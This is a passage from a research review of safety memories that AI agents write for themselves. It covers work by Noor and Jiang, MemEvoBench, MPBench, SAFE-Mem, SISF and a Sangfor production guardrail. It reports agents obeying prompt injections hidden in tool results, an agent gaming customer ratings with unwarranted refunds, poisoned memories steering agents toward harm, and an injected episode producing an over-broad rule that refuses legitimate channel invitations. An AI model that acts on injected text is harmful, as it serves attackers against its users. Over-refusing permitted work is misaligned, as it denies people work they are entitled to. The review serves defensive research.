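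In a simulated customer-service job, an agent's behaviour stayed stable until round 60, then suddenly got worse. The researchers tested it on ten queries after every ten rounds. According to the logs, shortly before the decline the agent had granted an unreasonable refund and received a high rating. It then began to treat refunds as a way to earn good ratings. This is a single run with very few test queries, but it shows how an agent can form a habit from one misleading reward.

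Shao and colleagues also wrote 40 cases in which past experience favoured a harmful shortcut. In one, a medical agent's memory favoured reassurance, and the agent told a user who had been shot to try deep breathing. The seven models they tested made no unsafe choices without the memories, but made them 71.8% of the time on average when the memories were included.

Telling the agents to treat memories as references and decide for themselves reduced this to 51.4%. The same instruction raised the coding agent's refusal rate from 54.4% to 66.9%, reversing only about a quarter of the earlier drop.

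### MemEvoBench

*MemEvoBench* (Xie, Guo and colleagues, 2026) tested nine models on 108 question cases about subjects such as health, finance and privacy, and on 83 tasks that involve tools such as email. Each case comes with a mixture of sound and misleading memories, which Claude Opus 4.5 generated and people reviewed. The tested models therefore did not make the initial errors themselves.

The misleading memories are rarely outright false. One might record that coffee cured somebody's headache but leave out the cautions a doctor would add. Each case has three rounds of related queries, and the system adds the model's answer to the memory after each round. In some runs, a simulated user also praises risky shortcuts and complains about cautious answers.

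GPT-5.2 decided whether each response was safe or misled. These are the misled shares in the third round, averaged over the nine models.

| | Questions | Questions, biased feedback | Tool tasks | Tool tasks, biased feedback |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flawed memories | 75% | 86% | 84% | 90% |
| Safety instructions added | 55% | 70% | 83% | 87% |
| Correction tool added | 35% | 50% | 76% | 82% |

On the questions, most of the harm from the memories appeared in the first round. The misled share was 76% in that round and 75% in the third, so saving the model's own bad answers didn't raise it overall. With biased feedback from users, the share rose from 76% to 86%. The biased feedback therefore seems to matter more than the build-up of bad answers.

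Xie and colleagues also ran three of the models on the questions without memory. In the first round, Gemini 2.5 Pro's misled share was 27% without memory and 67% with it, which is strong evidence that the flawed memories caused harm.

The tool tasks provide no such evidence. In the third round, the two models Xie and colleagues tested failed on 88% and 89% of tasks without memory, and on 84% and 89% with the flawed memories. Their failure rates also rose from round to round without memory, so the later tasks are probably just harder.

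Safety instructions helped on the questions but hardly at all on the tool tasks. The correction tool, which lets the model rewrite a misleading memory before it answers, did better on both, but on the questions the model also had web search. Qwen3-Next-80B was misled on 26% of third-round questions with both tools and on 65% with no memory. Correcting bad memories can't explain why the model did better than it did with no memory, so search must have supplied useful knowledge or made the model more careful. On the tool tasks, where the models had no web search, the correction tool reduced how often they were misled by only about 8 percentage points.

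Xie and colleagues noticed that models underestimated a risk when their memories recorded only the times that taking it had turned out well. SED's store has the opposite gap because it records harmful episodes but never legitimate ones. This might lead an agent to overestimate the danger of ordinary actions, though MemEvoBench doesn't test that.

### Losing the details through rewriting

A lesson can also start out correct and go wrong later, when a model rewrites it to make room for new material. *Agentic Context Engineering* (2025) describes two ways this happens in task memory. Brevity bias is a tendency towards short, generic advice. Context collapse occurs when a model rewrites its whole accumulated memory at once into a much shorter summary, and its performance then drops sharply.

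Rewriting can also change the meaning of what remains. In one case from *Memory Is a Derivation* (2026), a woman's plan to build an academy became a statement that she was already building it. Across three models, replacing a correct memory with a distorted one raised the failure rate by 84 to 93 percentage points on questions that depended on the memory. *Governing Evolving Memory in LLM Agents* (2026) illustrates a similar change with a mild preference that becomes stronger each time a model summarises it. A safety rule could change in the same way, so that "check with the user before paying a new supplier" becomes "do not pay new suppliers".

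*Useful Memories Become Faulty When Continuously Updated by LLMs* (Zhang, Lin and colleagues, 2026) tested whether repeated rewriting does this kind of damage even when the source material is correct. GPT-5.4 wrote lessons from correct solutions to 19 visual puzzles that it could already solve without memory. When it wrote the lessons from all the puzzles together, it still solved every one. When it updated them after each puzzle, its accuracy fell to 52.6% by the tenth round. Both sets of lessons were based on the same solutions, so the damage came from the way the model updated its memory.

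Coding agents were also given full control over their own memory, including the ability to revise and delete entries. The scores are percentages of puzzles solved.

| Model | No memory | Best score | After 400 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 78 | 80 | 68 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 40 | 58 | 48 |
| GLM 5.2 | 22 | 44 | 22 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 28 | 40 | 18 |

Part of each fall is probably chance, because the best of many scores tends to be a lucky one. But only Claude Sonnet 5 ended with a higher score than it had without memory, so for the other three models the memory had stopped helping or become harmful.

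Zhang, Lin and colleagues identify several causes. The models grouped problems that had little in common, fitted lessons too closely to a narrow set of examples, and dropped the conditions under which a lesson applied. Dropping conditions is the most worrying of these for a safety store, because it makes rules too broad. LiSA rebuilds its rules from the full bank of reports, which may offer some protection because it resembles the single pass that worked well in these experiments. But the experiments used puzzles and other ordinary tasks, so it is uncertain how quickly safety rules would deteriorate.

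### Is it safer to keep the episodes?

One way to avoid faulty lessons is to store the original episodes and let the model read those. Wang, Panaganti and Zhou compared several designs on simulated household, shopping and science tasks. On average across three models and three benchmarks, agents completed 53.5% of new tasks with stored episodes and 49.0% with stored lessons, while a standard agent with neither completed 40.6%.

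The best design, at 59.9%, kept only the episodes, wrote fresh guidance for a task when this seemed useful, and discarded it afterwards, so lessons can help without becoming permanent. Some of the gain may come from the fact that this design also learns when to write guidance and what kind to write. Wang, Panaganti and Zhou also found associations between earlier and later lessons, which fits their idea of error reproduction but doesn't prove it. The loop could still occur in their own design, because bad guidance can influence the episodes that the agent saves.

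In the tests of SED and EchoSafe, by contrast, written lessons worked better than raw records. SED's comparison counted only successful attacks, so an over-broad rule could improve the result while blocking legitimate work. EchoSafe's score also counted wrongful refusals. An operator who keeps the transcripts alongside the rules, as SED does, can check a suspicious rule against them.

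## Can an attacker influence a store that only the model writes?

An attacker can deliberately cause the kind of false lesson that self-poisoning produces by accident. Only the model writes to the store, but it writes about requests, web pages and tool results that other people control.

### The remaining ways in

An attacker cannot plant text in an external corpus if the system doesn't use one, but several other routes to the store remain.

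An attacker can influence the store most directly through a request, because a user who gets a jailbreak past the agent also supplies the transcript from which SED writes its next rule. An outsider without an account can do much the same by planting an instruction in a web page, an email or another tool result, because SED's judge and writer both read what the tools returned. LiSA learns from users' reports and MEMBRANE from verdicts on past interactions, and a hostile user might falsify either. Le and colleagues also suggest that operators could ship SED with rules distilled in advance from recorded attacks, which would give whoever supplied the recordings some influence too.

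The attacker can succeed without making the agent do anything harmful. *0%, 45%, or 99%* (2026), a study of how much credit guardrails deserve for refusals, points out that an attacker who can't get a guarded system to answer a harmful request may still get it to refuse ordinary ones.

### One injection, one over-broad rule

Noor and Jiang did this to SED in AgentDojo's Slack environment, where an agent reads messages and manages channels. They hid an instruction in content the agent would read during a task. The instruction was to add an outside user to a private channel, which the real user had not requested. The agent complied, SED's judge correctly marked the episode as harmful, and the writer turned the episode into a rule.

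The agent should learn not to change a channel's membership because of an instruction in retrieved text. The writer could instead produce a broader rule that treats all membership changes as unsafe. That rule would stop the attack, but it would also block a manager's request to add a new colleague to the team's channel.

The protected agent ran on Nemotron, a 30B model, while a DeepSeek model did the judging and writing. In each of ten repetitions, the researchers built a store, froze it, and gave the agent five legitimate tasks that involved adding or inviting people, four unrelated tasks, and six trials of the original injection. The control stores lacked the poisoned episode but included one ordinary injection, so the comparison separates the poison's effect from the effect of having any rules.

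With a control store, the agent completed all 50 attempts at the membership tasks. After one poisoned episode it completed 18, and every repetition had at least one refusal. The agent still completed every unrelated task, and the original injection failed in all 60 attempts. An operator who watched only the attack figures would therefore see no failures.

Further poisoned episodes didn't broaden the rule. Later harmless use partly restored success on the legitimate tasks, to roughly 60–65%, but the task of adding several people at once stayed affected. The researchers never saw SED delete the rule.

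Learning from an injection doesn't usually ruin a store. The ordinary injection in the control stores didn't, and neither did the injections SED learned from in Le and colleagues' full AgentDojo run. The difference is probably the action the attacker chose. Adding someone to a channel is normal work, so a rule that describes the action but not who asked for it will block normal work too.

### Which agents are at risk?

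The poisoning can start only if the agent follows the injected instructions. In a separate test, Nemotron followed 7 of 8 injections in Slack and all 8 in a banking environment, while gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight model from OpenAI, followed 7 in Slack and 6 in banking. GLM-5.3 and Kimi K3 followed none. Noor and Jiang also class DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash as resistant in both environments, but the only result they report for it is 0 of 16 in banking.

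Eight attempts are too few to show that an agent is safe. An agent that obeyed 5% of injections would have a 66% chance of resisting all eight. But an attacker needs only one success, and would have a 92% chance of getting at least one in 50 independent attempts. GLM-5.3 and Kimi K3 are clearly harder to poison than Nemotron, but these tests can't show that they are immune.

On the other hand, an agent whose store already contains sound rules about injections is less likely to obey the next injection. A store that has been in use for months may therefore be harder to poison than a new one. Noor and Jiang don't report a test of this.

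### Five attempts that failed

Noor and Jiang also tried to corrupt SED more directly, in five ways.

- They tried to get the attacker's own instruction copied into a rule. The writer produced a defensive rule about the episode instead.
- They added other entries to crowd out a useful rule. SED ranks rules by relevance, so the useful one still came up.
- They introduced related rules in the hope that the organiser would combine them into an unsafe one. It kept the protection or strengthened it.
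- They put false claims of harmful success into tool results. The judge went by what the agent had actually done, and none of ten forgeries fooled it.
- They split a harmful outcome across several innocent-looking steps. The judge recognised the combined harm in all three cases.

These failures suggest that rule writing partly filters out an attacker's influence. The model writes a description of the attack and how to stop it, and little of the attacker's wording survives. But the attacker also chooses what happens in the episode, and the rule has to be about what happened. The attacker can therefore choose a rule's subject even without being able to dictate its text. The generalising that removes the attacker's wording also made the membership rule too broad.

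The evidence that the filter works is thin. The tests of the judge used ten and three cases, and one DeepSeek model did all the judging and writing. Noor and Jiang give no counts for the other three attempts, and they don't report a second round in which the attacker learned from its failures.

### Two remedies

Both remedies act when SED writes a rule. The first borrows from MEMBRANE and gives the writer a matched benign example alongside the harmful transcript. The second is a write gate that automatically checks how broad each proposed rule is before SED saves it.

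1. A model call writes eight legitimate requests of the same kind as the flagged action, with new names and channels.
2. Ordinary code checks whether the rule covers actions such as adding, inviting or granting access without any condition about who asked. A model call separately checks whether the rule would reject the eight requests. If either check fails, the rule is too broad.
3. The writer narrows a broad rule by adding an exception for requests that come from the user. The gate then tests it again, and allows at most two rewrites.
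4. The gate accepts the new version if it still detects the original attack and is no longer too broad. If no version passes, the gate keeps the narrowest one that detects the attack.

The table gives the share of legitimate membership tasks that each agent completed.

| Store | Nemotron | gpt-oss-120b |
|---|---|---|
| Poisoned | 52% | 44% |
| Poisoned, with a matched benign example | 82% | 72% |
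| Poisoned, with the broadness check | 88% | 60% |

The original injection still failed in all 60 attempts under each condition, so neither remedy cost any measured protection.

Nemotron's poisoned baseline is 52% here (95% confidence interval 38–65%), but it was 36% (18 of 50, interval 24–50%) in the main experiment. Noor and Jiang ran the remedies as a separate batch with its own baseline because each remedy has to generate the poisoned store afresh and the hosted model's behaviour varied between runs. The intervals overlap, so the exact size of the loss is uncertain, but all ten poisoned repetitions in both batches fell short of the control.

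It is also unclear which remedy is better. On Nemotron the remedies differ by only three tasks out of 50, and on gpt-oss the order is reversed. The gpt-oss figures cover just two tasks, both of which the model completes reliably without the poison. The number of attempts is unclear, since two tasks tried ten times each can't produce a rate of 44%.

The broadness check did better than the matched example on the task of adding several people at once, where Nemotron succeeded in 8 of 10 repetitions with the check and 3 of 10 with the example. A single benign example shows the writer only one legitimate use, while eight requests can cover several. The check left 15 proposed rules alone because they already accounted for who was asking. It narrowed nine others and failed on one.

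Noor and Jiang's main argument for the check is that nobody has to pick a benign example by hand. But they did choose the kinds of request it generates, including bulk additions, and the code looks specifically for membership actions. An operator worried about payments or deleted files would probably have to adapt both the request types and the code.

Even when the rule had the right exception, the agent still refused some legitimate actions that closely resembled the attack. Better rules alone may not fix this, because the problem is how the agent applies them.

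### Poisoning MEMBRANE

Choi and colleagues tested poisoning on their own system. They built a normal store from HarmBench, then added false lessons at rates of 10% and 20%. One attacker controlled the feedback but couldn't see inside the system, so every false lesson had to go through the usual planner, writer and code checks. A more powerful attacker wrote entries straight into the store. In separate tests, each attacker presented safe requests as unsafe to cause refusals and unsafe requests as safe to let attacks through.

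| At a 20% poisoning rate | Clean store | False feedback | Direct writes | Direct writes with reduced weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Benign requests refused (aim: cause refusals) | 10.8% | 15.4% | 32.1% | 10.8% |
| Attacks that succeeded (aim: let attacks through) | 2.1% | 2.5% | 2.1% | 2.1% |

Noor and Jiang quote the two false-feedback results together, which gives the impression that one poisoned store produced both. In the test that aimed to let attacks through, the false feedback mostly made the guard stricter, raising benign refusals from 5.0% to 9.2%.

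The rates are all consistent with a test of 240 requests. If the test was that size, the rise from 2.1% to 2.5% is one extra successful attack, and the rise from 10.8% to 15.4% is 11 extra refusals, which could partly be chance. The increase to 32.1% is far too large for chance to explain.

False feedback had little effect because the guard rarely received the poisoned entries. They appeared in 2.3% to 7.5% of lookups, and the relevance check removed at least a third of those. The guard also receives entries as background information, which it can disregard.

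The reduced weight in the last column is a limit based on provenance. MEMBRANE multiplies each entry's similarity score by a weight, normally 1, which Choi and colleagues set to 0.1 for unvetted writes. Even an unrelated entry has a similarity of about 0.5, so an entry weighted at 0.1 can't outrank any entry with the normal weight. In effect, this quarantines every unvetted entry, including any good ones, until somebody approves it.

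Choi and colleagues did not test an attacker who also knows the guard's prompt and writes entries whose "allow" side excuses harmful requests. That attacker would have a better chance of weakening the protection.

### Ordinary agent memory is easier to poison

Most research on poisoning concerns ordinary agent memory, which holds facts, preferences and procedures. *From Untrusted Input to Trusted Memory* (Dash, Ge and colleagues, 2026) describes four ways such memory gets written. An agent may obey an explicit instruction to remember something, follow a standing policy of saving whatever seems useful, summarise a long history, or turn a completed task into a procedure. SED resembles only the last. Its agent can't write to the store during a task, so a planted instruction to remember something has no direct effect.

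Dash and colleagues built MPBench, a benchmark of 3,240 attack cases in which the attacker can plant text in material the agent reads but can't pose as the user or access the memory. They tested two agents, OpenClaw and Hermes, both using gpt-oss-120b. On average across attack types, the malicious content reached memory in 34% of cases on OpenClaw and 67% on Hermes. Once there, it influenced a later session 17% of the time on OpenClaw and 65% on Hermes. Multiplying the two rates for each attack type and then averaging gives an overall success rate of about 5% for OpenClaw and 43% for Hermes.

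Both agents used the same model, so most of this gap must come from their design. Hermes saves material more readily and loads its memory into every session, whereas OpenClaw reads its memory only when the agent decides to search it.

Prompt-injection filters catch only some attacks. The best of four caught 84% of the attacks that contained explicit commands or other telltale patterns, but only 43% of those that looked like ordinary facts or records. Torres, Shrestha and Misra (2026), in *When Agents Remember Too Much*, also attacked personal assistants through incoming email. Across the agents they tested, about 98% of the poisoned messages entered memory, and about 60% later affected the agent's behaviour.

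*MemoryDojo* (Yang, Bullwinkel and colleagues, 2026) followed one poisoned tool result through five memory systems over long sequences of tasks. Four of the systems stored the poison in at least 97% of runs. The fifth, Mem0, stored it in 61%, possibly because it uses a model call to extract facts and drops the rest. The agent carried out the attacker's aim in 8% to 21% of subsequent tasks, depending on the system. When the researchers tuned the poisoned text to each system, the range rose to 9% to 46%. In all five systems, later sessions also wrote new entries that contained the poison.

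The attack had less effect when the memory already held many harmless conversations. In a test that mixed several kinds of work and began with about 50 of them stored, the attack affected at most 5.3% of later tasks. With Memora, the most affected system, the agent still acted on the poisoned content at least once in 45% of the runs.

In the untuned runs, the agent followed the poisoned text immediately in only 21% to 25% of cases, but the memory systems usually stored it anyway. An attack that fails at first can therefore still poison ordinary memory. SED is much less exposed to this because it stores only episodes that the judge labels harmful. This write gate probably protects against poisoning as much as the rewriting does.

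### Limiting what an entry may do

Filters try to recognise bad content. Li, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *SAFE-Mem*, instead restrict what the system may use an entry for, according to where it came from. Every stored claim has a kind, which is one of five levels. From weakest to strongest, they are description, attribute, preference, rule and permission. It also has an authority, the strongest kind that its source is entitled to establish, and a scope, the person that authority covers. A user's own words can establish anything up to a permission, but a web page can only describe. The level at which a claim $c$ may serve is

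$$\lambda(c) = \min\big(\kappa(c),\, \alpha(c)\big)$$

where $\kappa$ is its kind and $\alpha$ its authority. A request that needs a permission can use only claims at that level.

Suppose the agent reads on a web page that the company has approved a new supplier. The agent may repeat this if somebody asks what was on the page, but it can't treat the statement as permission to pay. The agent doesn't need to judge whether the page is malicious.

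On MPBench, SAFE-Mem cut attack success from 26.7% to 2.6% with GPT-5.6-terra and from 49.8% to 6.2% with GPT-4o-mini. With GPT-5.6-terra, it also raised correct recall of what users had asked the agent to remember from 75.9% to 86.3%. TMA-NM, a blunter defence, withholds everything derived from outside content. With the same model, its attack success rate was similar, at 2.7%, but its recall was 9.6%, because people often ask an agent to remember something along with outside material.

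With SAFE-Mem running on GPT-5.6-terra, the malicious claim was in memory in 38% of attack cases but reached the prompt for the later request in only 1.1%. Rewriting the attacks to target parts of SAFE-Mem's design changed their success rate by at most 1.4 percentage points on three models. Li and colleagues acknowledge two gaps. A user can be persuaded to endorse bad content, which then gains the user's authority, and a false fact can mislead the agent without claiming any authority.

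SAFE-Mem's labels probably wouldn't have solved SED's problem. When a model extracts a claim with outside text in view, SAFE-Mem gives the claim that text's low authority. Everything SED learns from an injection comes from a transcript that contains the attacker's text, so SAFE-Mem would label good and bad rules alike as descriptions, and SED couldn't use any of them as rules. It helps SED more to make each rule depend on who asked for the action, as the broadness check does. Source labels should be more useful for LiSA's reports and MEMBRANE's feedback, where the system may be able to tell contributors apart.

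### Lost usefulness or lost protection?

Poisoning reduced the usefulness of SED and MEMBRANE far more than it reduced their protection, partly because of what they store. SED's rules restrict the agent, so a bad rule tends to add refusals. To weaken the protection, an attacker would have to displace or distort a sound rule, and attempts to do this failed. Ordinary memory also contains guidance on what to do, so poisoned entries can direct the agent towards the attacker's goal.

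SED's writer generalises too far from one striking case, and agents with ordinary memory also form over-broad rules. In *OEP*, Wang, Lou and colleagues (2026) gave agents solutions that were correct but worked only in unusual circumstances, along with warnings about the consequences of ignoring them. The solutions contained no error for a filter to catch. The agents turned them into general rules, and the accuracy of one GPT-4o agent fell from 91% to 40% in mathematics and from 87% to 43% on medical questions. On tool tasks its accuracy fell only from 98% to 87%, but it took more than twice as many steps.

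An attacker could remove more protection by influencing a store that can grant permission than one that can't. A few false reports could put one of LiSA's "allow" rules in the prompt, and Kim and colleagues did not test LiSA with users who lie on purpose. MEMBRANE's entries also have an "allow" side, and Choi and colleagues' results there are reassuring only for the attackers they tested.

A defence that makes an agent less useful can also end up leaving it less protected. If the agent refuses for weeks to add colleagues to a channel, its operator may well switch the defence off.

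The SED result comes from a single preprint that tested one defence, one judge and writer model, and mainly one capability. It tested the attack only through content that the agent read. An attacker who is a user might succeed more easily. Kimi K3 resisted all 16 of Noor and Jiang's injections, but in Le and colleagues' tests some of AutoDAN-Turbo's jailbreaks still succeeded against it with SED running. Each success gives SED a harmful episode to learn from, and the attacker decides what that episode looks like. If many customers share one store, a single user's jailbreak could lead the agent to refuse everyone else's legitimate requests.

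## How are stored rules checked, corrected and withdrawn?

After the Slack attack by Noor and Jiang, SED's store held a rule that made the agent refuse to add colleagues to channels, and Noor and Jiang never saw SED delete it. To fix this, an operator would have to find the rule, learn why SED wrote it, narrow it, and make sure the old wording no longer reached the agent. Each step depends on records the system must keep from the start.

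### The records a correction needs

Suppose a manager complains about a refusal. With a log of the entries in the prompt for each request, the operator can find the rules that may have caused it. The episode that a rule came from then shows which attack the rule was meant to stop. The operator can test a narrower replacement against the same attack, which it should still stop. SED keeps a record of the source episode, including both the transcript and the judge's diagnosis.

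The operator also needs the earlier versions of the rule. If a rewrite made the rule too broad, the quickest repair is to restore the previous wording. The operator should keep evidence for and against a rule with the version that was in use when the evidence was collected. For example, the Developer Mode rule's 289 successes would be poor evidence for a rewrite that dropped half its conditions.

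A record of who or what approved each entry is useful when an approver turns out to be unreliable. If a judge with faulty instructions approved 200 lessons, the operator can pull all 200 for review instead of waiting for complaints about each one.

Deleting an entry doesn't always remove its lesson. SED's organiser merges rules and writes more general parent rules above them, so a false lesson can remain in a parent after the operator deletes the child. The operator therefore needs a way to trace an episode to every rule based on it. Correction is easier in LiSA because it rebuilds its rules from the full bank of reports, so removing a false report should also remove its influence at the next refresh.

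### Withdrawn but still in the prompt

Many memory systems use soft revocation, which marks an outdated record as invalid but keeps it to preserve the history for audits. Shen, Toyoda and Leung (2026), in *Revoked but Still Authoritative*, tested whether the mark stops the record from reaching an agent. They gave five memory systems an old policy that permitted something harmful, such as releasing software after a single review, and a new policy that prohibited it. They then asked an ordinary question about the subject and had an agent choose between a safe and an unsafe action.

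Two of the five systems returned the old policy despite its mark: Graphiti in its default settings, and mem0 only after the researchers switched off its normal filter for expired records. In every scenario, both systems ranked the old policy above its replacement. The agent received only the text of the two policies, without the mark or the dates, so it had no reliable way to tell which one was in force. The old policies also tended to use more absolute wording, which may have favored them in both the ranking and the agent's decision.

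The results below pool these two systems, nine models and ten trials per scenario. The researchers wrote both policies into memory themselves and marked the old one as revoked.

| Scenarios | Unsafe actions |
|---|---|
| Four with no opposing rule in the prompt | 81.0% (583 of 720) |
| The same, without the stored command to grant access | 86.7% (468 of 540) |
| Five with a prompt rule against the unsafe action | 12.9% (116 of 900) |
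| The same, without the backup-deletion scenario | 4.6% (33 of 720) |
| All nine, with revoked records filtered out before the agent reads them | 0% (0 of 1,620) |

The difference in unsafe actions between the group without a prompt rule (81.0%) and the group with one (12.9%) does not measure the rule's effect, because the groups cover different situations and Shen and colleagues never ran the same scenario with and without its rule. Models may refuse some actions in the second group, such as deleting audit logs, even without a rule. Backup deletion accounts for 83 of the 116 unsafe actions in that group. Its prompt rule allowed an exception with written approval, and its old policy contained a claim that it took precedence, so either could explain the high rate.

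The filter gives much clearer evidence, because researchers tested it on the same scenarios and models. Other defences lowered the overall rate far less. Telling the agent to disregard superseded facts lowered it only from 43.1% to 37.2%, because the agent still couldn't tell which facts were superseded. Checking the chosen action lowered it only to 18.1%, even though the researchers had told the checker which policies were revoked. Source labels like SAFE-Mem's wouldn't help here, because the old policy did come from the organisation.

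A filter can exclude revoked policies only if the memory system has marked them as revoked. When systems had to infer from ordinary text that one policy had replaced another, Zep marked the revocation in six of nine scenarios, Graphiti in four, and cognee, langmem and mem0 in none. However, Zep doesn't pass the mark on to the application.

Shen and colleagues built a guard that also looks for contradictory records and withholds the older one. On the memory system Zep, it reduced unsafe actions only from 364 to 315 out of 810. An early version guessed which record was older from the search ranking. On a system that supplied no dates, it withheld the current policy and kept the revoked one, and the unsafe rate rose from 0% to 100%.

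### Copies that outlive the entry

Filtering out a withdrawn entry doesn't remove what agents wrote while following it. In a further test on Graphiti, an agent acted on the revoked policy and the researchers stored its decision as a new record. When another agent then took on a related task with the filter on, it still acted unsafely in 71.6% of runs, because the filter doesn't remove records marked as current.

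That figure is for decisions written directly into the store. When Shen and colleagues passed the decisions through Graphiti's normal process for adding text, only 6% remained as current records, and the unsafe rate with the filter on was 7.5%. The size of the problem therefore depends heavily on how faithfully a system records its agents' decisions.

A second agent is also a poor reviewer if it reads the same store. When the first agent had acted unsafely, a reviewer given a separately worded question chose the unsafe action in 96.3% of cases. When the first agent's decision was not in the store, the reviewer still did so in 81.7% of cases, because it retrieved the same revoked policy. Filtering what every agent read from the store reduced the unsafe rate to zero for all of them.

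Shen and colleagues tested policies written by people, and the revoked ones gave permission. LiSA's "allow" rules are closer to those policies. A withdrawn SED rule that kept coming back would more likely cause needless refusals. In either case, the operator can keep withdrawn entries for audit in an archive that lookup doesn't search.

### Why a counter may never retire an outdated rule

To find outdated entries that should be withdrawn, many systems rely on a counter that goes up when an entry helps and down when it fails. *Many Steps into One* (Zhou, Rong and colleagues, 2026) shows that this method can fail badly when an entry becomes only partly wrong.

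The Developer Mode rule has 289 successes and 14 failures, a failure rate of about 5%. A simple counter that adds a point for each success and subtracts one for each failure would score it at 275. If attackers changed their methods and the rule began to fail a quarter of the time, every 100 uses would add 75 points and remove 25, so the score would keep rising despite the worse results. Even if the rule failed three times out of four, the score would reach zero only after about 550 uses, more than 400 of them failures.

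Even with a low starting count, unreliable rules can stay in storage permanently. ExpeL, a system that collects written insights from an agent's experience, gives each new insight 2 points and deletes it at 0. If each success adds a point and each failure removes one, an insight that fails a quarter of the time has a $(0.25/0.75)^2$, or one in nine, chance of ever being deleted.

SED's 40% success-rate threshold could be just as slow to take effect. If SED calculates the rate over a rule's whole history, the Developer Mode rule would need 420 failures in a row to drop below 40%.

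Zhou and colleagues recommend a score that measures evidence of a change. It rises with each failure, falls with each success and never goes below zero, so old successes don't build up credit. If a healthy entry fails with probability $q_0$ and an outdated one with probability $q_1$, a failure should count for

$$\frac{\ln(q_1/q_0)}{\ln\big((1-q_0)/(1-q_1)\big)}$$

times as much as a success. With $q_0 = 0.05$ and $q_1 = 0.25$ this is 6.8, or about 7. Here are both methods after the change, if the rule fails on the first of every four uses.

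| Uses since the change | Failures | Simple counter | Weighted score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 275 | 0 |
| 20 | 5 | 285 | 20 |
| 40 | 10 | 295 | 40 |

The system retires the entry when the weighted score reaches a threshold. If the threshold is set so that the system wrongly retires a healthy entry about once in 160,000 uses, the system detects this change after about 41 uses.

### When is it safe to reuse an entry?

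Zhou and colleagues retire bad entries quickly, and they also put each entry through a trial before it is used. During the trial, the model works out each answer from scratch, the system records what the stored entry would have answered, and a verifier checks both answers. The system then places a running bet that the entry is more useful than fresh reasoning, starting with a stake of 1. The entry may go into use once the stake reaches 20, because the chance of that ever happening is at most 5% if the entry is no more useful than fresh reasoning. When the facts behind an entry change, its trial starts again.

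Their central result is that this caution has an unavoidable cost. Suppose a good entry is right 95% of the time, a bad one is right 75% of the time, and the operator accepts a 5% risk of trusting a bad one. The number of checked uses needed to tell them apart is roughly

$$\frac{\ln(1/0.05)}{0.95\ln\frac{0.95}{0.75} + 0.05\ln\frac{0.05}{0.25}} \approx 21$$

If the operator checks one use in ten, the trial takes about 210 uses. If the facts change on average once in that time, about 63% of uses come before the entry has passed the trial. Zhou and colleagues prove that, in the worst case and for very small risks, no method based only on each entry's own checked results can do better. Entries that are used often can pass the trial quickly, but rarely used ones may be out of date before they pass.

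The experiments tested five open models of up to 8B parameters on factual questions and programming tasks, not safety rules. After a replay of 156 outdated entries, about half were still in use with counters modelled on ExpeL and *Agentic Context Engineering*, compared with 2% with the weighted score. On facts that changed naturally over the years, however, the counters were 3.5 percentage points more accurate than one certified version of the strict method, because slightly outdated entries were still useful.

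The guarantees require a verifier that is always right and, in their strongest form, notice of every relevant change. A knowledge base or a program's tests can come close to being such a verifier. A safety store usually relies on a model judge that makes mistakes, and new jailbreaks appear without notice. If refusals count as successes, as they may in SED, an over-broad rule won't be retired however heavily failures are weighted.

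### A system that deploys its own rules

*A Self-Improving Architecture for Dynamic Safety in Large Language Models* (Slater, 2025) describes the Self-Improving Safety Framework (SISF), which puts new rules into use without waiting for approval. SISF first checks each request against its stored rules. If the request passes, the model answers it, and GPT-4o judges the answer before the user sees it. If GPT-4o finds harm, it blocks the answer, and GPT-4 Turbo writes a rule to catch similar requests earlier. Each new rule is either a text pattern or a stored embedding with a similarity threshold.

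Before a policy takes effect, code checks that it has the right format. Nothing tests whether it blocks legitimate requests. People can see the policies on a dashboard and switch a policy off once it is in effect.

One policy came from a request to teach children how to access and use firearms. It blocks text in which a word such as "teach" is followed shortly by "children" or "kids" and then by "firearm", "gun" or "weapon". It would also block a parent's question about how to "teach my kids gun safety".

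Over five runs of 520 harmful requests, an average of 0.27% of attacks succeeded, and the policies wrongly blocked 4.38% of benign requests. The test was fairly easy because the attacks were undisguised. The low attack success rate is also due more to the judge than to the policies, as Slater acknowledges. The policies mainly save time and money by blocking many requests in about 15 milliseconds, while the judge needs a second or so. After learning from 260 requests, they caught 68.5% of another 260 without the judge.

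SISF wrote about 240 policies per run, nearly one for every harmful request that got past the existing ones. It doesn't merge or remove any. Slater points out that an attacker could cause SISF to write over-broad policies, but doesn't test this. Noor and Jiang's attack on SED shows the concern is realistic.

### A guardrail that waits for people

*Yesterday's Shield, Today's Spear* (Ming, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes a guardrail that Sangfor Technologies, a company in Shenzhen, has run in production since April 2026. Each update trains a new version of a 1.7B-parameter classifier rather than changing stored text rules, but it requires the same choice about when a lesson should take effect.

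An update starts only when Sangfor's security team confirms a new kind of failure and supplies a description with at least 30 examples. This takes about two hours. Language models then write about 4,000 harmful and benign training examples. Automated checks test their format, their labels and whether they cover the threat properly. To check the labels, a model turns the team's description into written instructions for telling harmful requests from similar harmless ones.

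The new classifier has to pass a test as well. Its score is F1, which here combines missed attacks and false alarms.

- Below 90 on the new threat, the system generates the training data again.
- At 95 or above, with no earlier threat down by more than 5 points, the classifier can be deployed.
- Anything in between gets a further round of corrective training.

After a second failure, people take over. Each version starts from the same base model and trains on all the data kept so far, so Sangfor can discard a bad update and return to the previous version. (Removing a single trained-in lesson is harder.)

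On gambling requests, the updated guardrail missed about 1% of harmful requests and blocked 1.5% of benign ones. On role-play jailbreaks, it missed 2.3% of harmful requests and blocked 1.7% of benign ones, whereas the original had blocked 67% of benign ones. The published scores appear to come from the same test sets used to decide whether to deploy, which would make them somewhat better than the guardrail's performance on new requests. The 5-point limit applies to each update separately, so small losses could add up over many updates, though they hadn't after six.

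| | SISF | Sangfor's guardrail |
|---|---|---|
| What starts an update | One answer that the judge finds harmful | A failure that the security team confirms |
| Check before use | Format only | Data checks and a test on new and earlier threats |
| Time to update | About 2 seconds | 16 to 24 hours |
| People's part | Can switch policies off afterwards | Confirm each threat and take over after two failures |
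| Benign requests blocked | 4.38% on average | 1.5% and 1.7% on two threats |

The error rates were measured on different requests, so they don't show which design is more accurate. Over two months, Sangfor's system handled 14 of 15 new threats without people taking over. The exception was an attack in a language for which the models wrote poor training data.

### Automatic deployment or human review?

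Automatic deployment is most valuable when a successful attack can be repeated before anybody reviews it. SED's judge reads an episode only after it ends, so the same jailbreak might work again until a new rule is in place. Of the two, only SISF deploys new policies within seconds, but speed matters less there because its judge would normally block a repeat of the attack. Holding a new policy back for a day would mostly add judge calls.

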